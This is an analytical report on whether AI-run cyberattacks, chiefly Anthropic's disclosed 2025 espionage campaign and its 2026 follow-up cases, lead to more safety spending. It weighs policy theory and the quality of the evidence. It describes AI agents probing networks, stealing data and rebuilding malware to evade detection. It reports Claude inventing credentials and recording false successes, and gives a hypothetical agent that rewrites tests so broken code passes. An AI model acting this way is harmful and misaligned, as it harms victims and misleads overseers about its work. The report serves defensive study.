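# AI-run cyberattacks as a trigger for safety spending: the disclosed cases, the anthrax precedent and where the money goes

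## What does it mean for an attack to trigger safety spending?

An AI-run cyberattack is an intrusion into a computer network in which an AI agent carries out most of the technical steps, while people choose the targets and approve the key decisions. Since 2025, AI developers have disclosed such attacks in threat reports, which describe how people abused a company's models and how the company responded. The best-known report describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a state-backed group.

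If a developer reports that an AI agent did most of the work of an espionage campaign, a government could spend more on protecting its own networks. The developer could hire more people to look for abuse, companies on the target list could buy better security, and a charitable foundation could pay researchers to study how to keep AI agents under control. It is also possible that nobody spends more than they had already planned. The usual precedent for a large response is the US government's much higher spending on biodefense (protection against biological weapons) after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in 2001.

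### Misuse and misalignment

A language model on its own produces text. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next, over many steps. A programmer can ask it to find out why a website crashes, then leave it to open the files, run the program, read the error messages and test a repair. An intruder can also use this process, because looking for a weak server, trying a stolen password and copying a database all involve running commands and using each result to choose the next one.

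Misuse is when people use an AI system to do harm. For example, a criminal might direct a coding agent to break into a hospital's computers and copy patient records. The agent does what its user wants, and the problem is the user's intent. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. In a small case of misalignment, an engineer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes.

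Each problem has its own kind of remedy. Misuse defenses stop or limit harmful use, as when a developer's staff notice that an account is probing other people's networks and close it. They also include patching and ordinary network security, although these would work just as well against a human intruder. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue intended aims and on detecting when they don't. One example is an experiment that compares an agent's behavior when it has been led to expect monitoring with its behavior when it hasn't.

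Some work addresses both criminal misuse of AI agents and unwanted actions by the agents themselves. A system that records and reviews every command an agent runs, for example, could catch both. The size of this overlap between the two kinds of spending matters because a funder worried about criminals has no obvious reason to pay for alignment research. A bank that loses records to a criminal using a coding agent will want better security, but it has a much weaker motive to ask what the agent might have done without a criminal directing it.

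### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is an event, such as an attack, that leads funders to commit money they otherwise would not have, or to commit it sooner.

- An attack is a deliberate act by people who mean to do harm or to take something.
- An accident does harm that nobody intended. An incident in which an AI model misbehaves without any human attacker belongs in this group.
- A demonstration shows that a harm is possible without inflicting it on anyone, as when researchers let an AI agent loose on a test network and publish how far it got.
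- An expert statement, such as an open letter from scientists, offers a warning and the reputations of the people who signed it.

Attacks, accidents, demonstrations and expert statements give a funder different things to react to. An attack has victims and a culprit, and an accident usually has at least the victims. A sceptical official can dismiss a demonstration as artificial and a statement as opinion. Some real cases don't fit neatly into one category. When a company discloses an attack that outsiders have little means of inspecting, the event is an attack, but the public gets something closer to an expert statement about one.

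### Focusing events and policy windows

The idea that disasters move governments is an old one in political science, and most of the current vocabulary comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon pictured US federal policymaking as three separate streams. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem stream as the many problems competing for officials' attention and the policy stream as the proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

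A policy window opens when three conditions hold at once: attention to a problem is high, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress how easily this fails, since attention can shift to another problem before anyone has dealt with the first, and most windows close unused. The need for a ready solution matters especially for AI, because alignment research mostly consists of open questions, which are harder to budget for at short notice than network security, an established industry with products and prices.

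Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", for a "crisis or disaster that comes along to call attention to the problem". The definition was loose. It took in powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience, and Birkland (2018) has argued that it was too broad. Thomas Birkland had by then supplied a stricter one. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, published in 1997, analyzed the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and set these conditions for a potential focusing event:

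- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that greater harm could follow.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Cyberattacks fit the conditions awkwardly because intruders hide. The sudden moment is usually the disclosure rather than the intrusion, and the victim, the developer and some officials may have known for weeks before the public hears. A run of threat reports may also work less like an earthquake than like what Kingdon called an indicator, a measure that documents a problem as it changes. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between indicators and sudden events. They note that when case counts in an epidemic rise fast enough, the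 effect on government resembles that of a sudden disaster.

According to the same account, an event has more influence if it is sudden, especially when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and if it is severe. Its influence also depends on how the responsible agencies are organized and how people describe the event, because the description defines the problem and narrows the range of solutions. For AI, the description may determine who gets the money. Calling an espionage campaign the work of foreign spies draws attention to network security, while calling it the work of software that followed the spies' orders draws attention to the developer's controls, and perhaps to how the developer trained the model.

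### Attention without money

Kingdon wrote that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda". But according to later research by DeLeo and colleagues, many disasters never produce the mobilization that changes an agenda, and single events tend not to open windows for policy change because experience has to accumulate. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. Alexandrova's *Upsetting the agenda* covers more than two decades of decisions by the European Council, where EU heads of government meet. Humanitarian and geopolitical considerations shaped which outside crises the Council's members took up, and they never discussed some striking events.

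There are exceptions. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security around the world. But these are the cases everyone remembers, so they are a poor sample for judging what disasters usually do.

A broader sample, however, gives a different result. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015, using governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, for their progress on 22 disaster-protection activities. It found essentially no relationship between changes in those scores and the number of floods, storms and other hazards each country suffered, or the deaths, economic losses and people affected. If anything, harder-hit countries improved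 slightly less. Deaths from these hazards were almost three times the country's long-term average in Australia and well below its average in Canada, yet policy scores barely changed in either country.

Sixty-three of the 85 countries in that study reported improvement, including countries without bad floods. Anyone who looked only at a country that improved its policies after a bad flood would probably have credited the flood, though the country might have improved anyway. The study is a limited guide to AI because governments scored themselves, the scores measure policy rather than spending, and natural hazards have no culprit to punish or deter.

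Budgets are harder to change than agendas. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting attention for an idea from adoption, the formal choice of that idea over its competitors. Paying for the idea is a further step. *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2012) compared how well government speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and Britain followed the public's view of the most important problem from 1951 to 2003. Speeches tracked public concern best, and the response weakened as decisions had to pass through more institutional obstacles. A president can quickly change the subject of a speech, but a budget has to get past committees, existing commitments and everyone who already receives money.

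Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts this pattern of long periods of tiny adjustments with rare, very large jumps. *The shape of the budget* (Cavalieri, 2025) found it in the 1995–2022 budgets of every European country it examined. According to the theory, a shift of attention is necessary for a jump but not sufficient. A crisis doesn't always increase spending either. The eurozone debt crisis drove significant cuts, while the COVID-19 pandemic explained almost none of the budget changes that Cavalieri measured.

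Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) reach a similar view in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, their introduction to 14 new studies. Crises can create opportunities for policy change, but they can also reinforce inertia or produce symbolic responses. Some do bring windfalls. One of the studies, of county budgets in a single US state, found that poorer counties were especially likely to use the opportunity to expand their spending dramatically. None of this work concerns AI-run attacks, but it suggests starting from the expectation that most attacks will affect speeches more than budgets, with occasional spending increases that could be very large.

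DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters send more funds to existing institutions and programs without examining whether those programs work. This disappoints scholars who study whether governments learn from disasters. A disaster that led to such a law would still count as a trigger in the sense used here, because it led to more spending, but that spending favours whoever already has a program to expand.

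### Authorization and appropriation

A large sum in a new US law may not be money that an agency can spend, because Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization creates or continues the program and often limits what Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation, normally in a separate act, gives an agency the legal power to spend a stated amount. Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing.

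Suppose that after an attack Congress authorizes $100 million a year for five years to defend hospitals against AI agents. Headlines will report a $500 million program. But if the next appropriations act provides $30 million, the agency can spend only $30 million that year, and the rest depends on later votes. A president's budget request comes even earlier in the process and is not binding. Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation outside the annual cycle, which is the quickest way to provide federal money after an emergency.

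Private funders have no such formal procedure, but a similar gap exists between what they announce and what they spend. A company may announce a multi-year commitment, or promise free use of its products and count that use at list price. A foundation may open a call for proposals long before it pays a grant.

### Five tests for a trigger

Money that appears after an attack may have nothing to do with the attack. Five questions help to tell the cases apart.

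1. Did the money come after the event? The date that counts is the date of the decision, not of the announcement. US agencies begin work on their budget requests more than a year before the fiscal year starts on October 1, so a program unveiled weeks after an attack may well be older than the attack.

2. Do the funders cite the event? A reference in a law, a budget document or a grant announcement is better evidence than a journalist's inference. It is still weak taken alone, since anyone with a plan in a drawer has good reason to attach it to the week's news. Silence does not settle the matter either, because governments often avoid discussing intrusions.

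3. Is it new money or relabelled money? A developer that has long employed an abuse team can start to describe the team's salaries as spending on AI safety. An agency can move funds from one program to another under a new name. The funder's total budget is the thing to check: if the total did not rise, some other activity probably paid.

4. Does the sum exceed the existing trend? A program that grew from $100 million to $120 million in the year before an attack was on course for about $144 million if it kept growing at the same rate. If it then receives $150 million, the attack plausibly explains $6 million of the increase, not $30 million. A comparison over several years is better, because an event may only bring spending forward, with a high year followed by a low one. That still meets the definition of a trigger, but it adds much less than the high year suggests.

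5. What purpose does the money name? "AI security" and "AI safety" can each cover misuse defenses, alignment research or both, so the label settles little. The description of the work says more: who will do it, on what systems, and whether the danger it addresses is a person giving harmful orders or a model acting on its own. Where the description fits both, the sum belongs to the overlap, and counting all of it as alignment research would overstate what the attack had paid for.

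## What happened in the 2025 espionage case, and how well is it established?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced that spies had used its coding agent to do most of the work of breaking into other organizations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's 13-page report, gives the full account. Public accounts of the case rely largely on that report and on later statements by Anthropic's staff.

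### The campaign in outline

Anthropic attributed the attacks with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests what its models could do in the wrong hands, gave more detail under oath that December, in testimony published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. One of its automated detection systems raised an alert in mid-September, and human investigators took over. Over the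 next ten days, the company closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

The public learned of the case about two months after its detection, so Anthropic, the authorities or a victim could already have decided to spend money because of it.

The group misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without breaking into Anthropic itself. It wrote its own software around the agent to pass it tasks, track the results and move each intrusion from one stage to the next. The operators posed as legitimate security testers.

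### Who did what

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once, almost without guidance | Set the direction and reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for weak points and prepared and tested ways to use them | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
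| 4. Moving through the network | Gathered credentials and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorized access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote up the whole operation | No role that Anthropic described |

The human operators did the most work at the start and afterwards mainly approved the next steps. Anthropic's web summary estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The model worked most independently in the fifth phase, when it went through large volumes of stolen material that analysts would otherwise have had to read. Anthropic also found signs that the operators later handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

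The report gives two examples comparing the model's time with the operator's. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, getting in and looking around, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours on copying a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

Those figures leave out what was probably the largest human job, building the software around Claude. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built this software and that it was the hardest part of the whole system. An operator could then enter a target and click a button. The minutes of review therefore cover the human work needed to run one more intrusion with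 a finished system, and little of the work needed to build it.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The best-known figure from the case is that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the sources differ on what was measured. In the full report, the figure is a share of "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on technical steps rather than choosing targets and deciding when to go further. The same passage, however, gives the human share as 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which is a different quantity. In the web summary, the figure is a share of the campaign. Graham's written testimony refers to campaign tasks, and his spoken testimony refers to work that previously required humans.

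A share of tasks may differ from a share of hours, and neither measures how much each contribution mattered. In the two worked examples, the operator's time is roughly 3 to 5 percent of the total if the shortest human times are paired with the shortest machine times and the longest with the longest. The 10 to 20 percent figure is therefore not simply a ratio of those times. It may include other human work or be a rougher judgement. The report gives no formula and doesn't explain what counts as one unit of work.

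Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, far too fast for a person typing questions and reading answers. Anthropic also noticed that Claude took in a lot of data but produced comparatively little text. It took this as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen files on its own, since explaining them to a person would have produced more text.

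The speed is good evidence that software was driving the operation, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed. Ordinary scripts also send many requests per second, and network scanners were automatic before language models existed. Claude was running many such standard tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised this problem the day after the disclosure, in comments that CyberScoop reported. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, which tasks standard tools could have done anyway, or how often people had to step in.

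Anthropic also had to correct the peak request rate in its web summary, which it first gave as thousands per second. On November 14 it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate at least hundreds of times lower. The corrected rate is still faster than a human could type, so it supports Anthropic's argument, but the mistake was large and readers had few other numbers.

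The company's investigators had much more to go on than a count of requests. The report describes what the model did at each stage in enough detail to suggest that they could read the exchanges, which would put them in a good position to judge whether the model or a person was choosing the next step. The "80 to 90 percent" figure is best read as an informed judgement that the AI did most of the technical work. That is enough to call the campaign an AI-run attack but not a fully automatic one, and Klein told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic.

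Anthropic's other estimate, which is preliminary, may matter more to people who set budgets. Graham testified that the group needed only one human operator to manage the work of a ten-person team. If that is even roughly right, a spy agency could attempt several times as many intrusions with the same number of skilled staff.

### Invented results

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It produced credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that the operators therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

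Careful checking is hard to reconcile with two to ten minutes of review. Some errors are quick to catch, since a false password fails on first use, but a worthless file that the model has labelled as valuable would take longer to spot. Anthropic did not publish how often either kind of error occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the labor the operators saved went back into checking.

The errors could also have inflated the count of successful intrusions, because Claude wrote the campaign's records and, according to Graham, sometimes recorded a success that had not happened. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the handful of intrusions, but did not explain how. The natural way would have been to ask the organizations concerned, which it was notifying anyway.

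The model's invented findings are the only part of the case that looks at all like misalignment, because the operators did not want them. But they helped the victims, since a model that reported its results more accurately would have made the group more effective.

### Who was behind it

In its November report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state without giving reasons. The New York Times pointed this out immediately, in a story The Star also ran as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic had not disclosed how it learned of the hackers or identified them, and it named none of the 30 targets.

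Klein and Graham later explained the attribution to China in general terms. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to reach its Claude accounts. By their accounts, the operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks, stopped at weekends and appeared to observe Chinese public holidays.

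The office hours are probably the weakest of these clues, because they would fit many employers in that part of the world and someone who wanted to look Chinese could keep them. Overlap with the infrastructure of known groups is much stronger evidence if it is specific, but Anthropic has only described the overlap, not published it. Klein said there was more that he could not divulge.

Some observers found the attribution odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said a Chinese state group could have used a private model, out of sight of an American company with a large security team. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. The pseudonymous security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic at all if China was doing so well in AI. Graham's explanation, in his testimony, was that the group used an American model because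 American models were the best available. This is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so. Graham also used the point to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China.

China responded on November 14, when a Bloomberg reporter raised the case at a regular briefing. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed "groundless accusations" made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. A government would say this whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is very weak evidence either way. Lin's complaint about the lack of evidence was a fair criticism of the published report, and the reasons Anthropic gave later describe the evidence without letting anyone inspect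 it.

Two later descriptions are a little more cautious than "high confidence". MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists the attacker as having a "likely China nexus". *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, attributes the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Neither is a retraction. Chinese state involvement still seems likely, but only Anthropic and its partners have seen the evidence.

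### The security researchers' objections

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which security companies normally release when they report an intrusion. These are traces, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organizations can look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

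The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected more of the criticism. A specialist who writes as djnn said the paper left out details including the tools, the kind of information stolen and any advice on how to recognize an AI agent in a network, and concluded that outsiders could verify very little. The article contrasted the paper with the work of the security firm Volexity, which a month earlier had reported on another group it believed was using language models and had published indicators along with its reasoning.

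Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham repeated this under oath and said the recipients included rival AI developers. Beaumont's complaint is also somewhat inconsistent. If existing security products already catch the tools in question, a list of them would have protected few people.

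But published indicators are also evidence that outsiders can check, and private sharing doesn't replace that. An outside expert could have compared the addresses with those of known Chinese groups, or found the same traces at an undisclosed victim. The critics were right about this, and the later testimony doesn't resolve their objection.

Anthropic's silence about the victims is easier to defend. Organizations that have lost secrets to spies rarely want to announce it, and a developer that exposed them would get less cooperation next time. But the silence leaves the public with no named victim who can confirm or dispute the story and no estimate of the damage.

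Other researchers doubted the substance of the claim. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent referred to the model's share of the work, not how often it succeeded or obeyed, and the company had said that the model often got things wrong. The claim was not technically far-fetched even in 2025, since researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker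 it investigated.

Ars Technica also asked whether the group would have done better with traditional methods, which nobody can answer without a comparison group, and what use the automation was if so few intrusions succeeded. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little human effort. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven, which a spy agency might consider a good result for a few hours of an operator's attention. The publication also said the attackers had invented nothing new. Graham conceded this to Congress and said the change was in the speed and scale of familiar methods.

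### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics thought Anthropic had published such a thin report out of self-interest. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it "marketing guff". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes how Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded when Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation after the disclosure. LeCun told Murphy that he was being played, and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that the government would regulate open-source models out of existence. This would be regulatory capture, in which a company persuades the government to write rules that burden its competitors.

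The Decoder also cited a similar accusation from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had charged Anthropic with "fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) dates that remark to October 14, a month before the disclosure, so Sacks was not judging the espionage report. The quarrel over Anthropic's motives was already under way, and many people in Washington would have read the report with their minds made up.

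The suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because the report does promote Claude. It argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defense, and mentions that Anthropic's own investigators relied on it heavily. But the company was also admitting that foreign spies had used its product to break into government agencies and that its safeguards had not stopped them in time, which is not something companies usually want to advertise. The report also doesn't propose restricting open-source models, which was the heart of LeCun's charge, and LeCun himself worked for a company that had released many such models. Both sides had obvious interests, but either could still be telling the truth, so their motives don't help much in deciding the facts.

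### Confirmation and repetition

The case has appeared in many documents since November 2025, but their number does not corroborate it. MITRE's catalogue entry looks the most authoritative. It breaks the campaign down into standard techniques, each with a code number and a description of how the attackers used it. Every row cites the same reference, so the entry is not a second investigation, but it shows that MITRE considered the case important enough to record and puts the details into a form defenders can use.

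The House Homeland Security Committee's letter inviting Anthropic to testify (2025) has the same limitation. Its two-page account of the case has 12 footnotes, of which 11 cite Anthropic's report and the other cites a newspaper story from the day the report came out. The letter contains no confirmation from any government agency. Researchers have also built on the report. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites Anthropic in treating the campaign as a qualitative change. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further and says the campaign settled a previously theoretical question.

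Some retellings have exaggerated the claim. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) accurately called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline, but a 2026 page on the committee's website describes it as the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner spoke of an attack on the United States and its organizations, although Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not said so. Whether the targets were American could matter for spending, because Congress finds it easier to pay for defense against attacks on Americans.

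Anthropic added some detail in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group, GTG-1002, with hundreds of other accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from MITRE's catalogue, against a median of 16, but dozens of less dangerous actors had also used about 30. It received the maximum risk score of 100 mainly because of how it had chained the steps together with an AI agent. Guru and colleagues also wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The added detail is consistent with the original report, but all three work for Anthropic, Klein led the team behind the first report, and the scoring system is the company's own.

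Outsiders could in principle check parts of the story. A victim could confirm that an intrusion happened, when, and what the intruders took. A company that received the private indicators could say whether they matched a known Chinese group. But a victim couldn't confirm that the AI did "80 to 90 percent" of the work, because a victim's records show the commands that arrived, not whether a person or a model chose them. Apart from the attackers, only Anthropic has the attackers' exchanges with the model, which would show this, so the figure rests on Anthropic's word unless it lets an independent auditor read the logs.

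The campaign's existence is the best-established part of the account. Anthropic described it to Congress under oath and told authorities, victims and competitors about it, any of whom could have exposed a fabrication. The number of targets, the number of successful intrusions and the link to the Chinese state are less certain, because the public has only the company's summary of evidence that others may have seen. The exact division of work between the model and its operators, which made the case famous, is the least certain.

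### What Anthropic asked for

The report ends with recommendations that are almost entirely about stopping misuse. Anthropic urged AI developers to keep investing in safeguards against harmful use of their platforms. It also called for companies to share more information about threats, and for better detection methods and stronger safety controls. It advised security teams to try using AI for tasks such as spotting intrusions, finding weaknesses and responding to incidents. The company said it had improved its own classifiers for flagging suspicious cyber activity and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

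Graham asked Congress for much the same things, plus government testing of new models for dangerous capabilities and continued limits on chip exports to China. Neither the report nor the testimony included a funding figure or a request for alignment research, which this case gave little reason to request.

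## What other AI-run intrusions have been disclosed?

The espionage campaign was one of a series of AI-run intrusions, and it was not the first that Anthropic disclosed. A series of attacks is a reason to fund permanent staff and annual budgets, rather than the one-off emergency payment that suits a single attack. But people also get used to repeated attacks, so a later one may attract less attention even if it does more harm.

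### Data extortion in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) came out in August, about three months before the company disclosed the espionage campaign. It describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal obtained patient records, Social Security numbers, bank details and documents covered by US arms-export rules.

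The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, although Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

The criminal directed the operation through standing instructions to the agent, which covered preferred methods and which kinds of target to put first. Within those instructions, the agent decided how to get into each network, which data to copy and how to word the threats. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal left more of the judgement to the model than the spies did in the espionage campaign, where people approved what to take. Anthropic gave no estimate of the agent's share of the work, but its description fits an AI-run attack.

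Anthropic responded with misuse defenses: it banned the accounts, built an automated screening tool for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with the authorities. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify about the espionage campaign rather than the earlier extortion case, which had hit hospitals and emergency services. A foreign government's involvement may have mattered more in Washington than novelty or the kind of victim.

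The August report also covers a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have produced working ransomware alone. The case falls outside the definition of an AI-run attack because Claude helped make the ransomware but did not carry out the break-ins.

### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved intrusions in which AI agents did much of the technical work.

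| Operation | Operators | Organizations | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking, with methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage | More than 20 | Targets that the group planned to attack, scouted or attacked |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime collective | About 200 in one breach | Customers whose data the intruders took through a single software supplier |
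| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Roughly 50 | Targets |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Roughly 30 in four days | AI companies attacked |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Targets, of which the activist got inside at least 14 |

These numbers are hard to compare, and most give little indication of how many break-ins succeeded. Press accounts have blurred the difference between targeting an organization and breaking into it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian-linked campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, but some of those may have appeared only in the group's plans.

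Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 matches public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of the group's targets belonged to Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service, or to companies that make drones. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

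The group used AI at every stage. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic warned that, at least in theory, a capable attacker could now get around new defenses faster than defenders could produce them. A person still chose each target, but some scheduled jobs kept copying files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

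The evidence for this case is better than the evidence for the 2025 espionage campaign. Microsoft had published its own report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, so part of the account does not depend on Anthropic. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several of the September operations. Critics had faulted it for withholding such indicators in November 2025.

**The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.** ShinyHunters is known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it. Anthropic found several clusters of activity, each with its own tools, and concluded that they belonged to one operation. The intruders took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also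 claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic did not say whether this was true.

This group gave its agents more freedom than the Russian-linked group did. Operators often set a general goal and left the details to the agent, and sometimes they didn't understand the victim's systems themselves. In one case, the intruders collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another, they took roughly three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems, so the whole attack could happen between a security team's weekday morning meetings.

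GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, probably operated from Changsha, in Hunan province. It included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic called the operation espionage and noted that the public documents the group gathered matched the interests of a state intelligence service, but did not say that a government directed it.

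The group obtained student data from an education-technology company, citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency and access to a retailer's live systems. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected public documents on a fixed schedule without human involvement. People were more directly involved in the break-ins, and Anthropic wrote that they did this hands-on work only against victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency unless the agents carried it out largely by themselves.

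In one of the remaining two operations, GTG-50020, a criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. In the other, GTG-50029, an activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a single campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. The activist worked alone, using agents and stolen access to AI services.

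Anthropic qualified its claims about autonomy by noting that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to choose and how to make money from the results. It also noted that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. A funder who cares mainly about damage therefore has no particular reason to focus on the most automated attacks.

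The company also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and said they were not typical misuse. They show that spies, criminals, students and a lone activist had all used AI to run attacks, so the espionage campaign was not a one-off. But they cannot show how common such attacks are or how fast they are growing.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

A June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues comes closer to showing a trend. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the study includes only those for which investigators had enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

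Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account could still get a substantial score when one was missing. For example, an account used to build working malware could score highly without any known victim. The score is a guide to which accounts deserve attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

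The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

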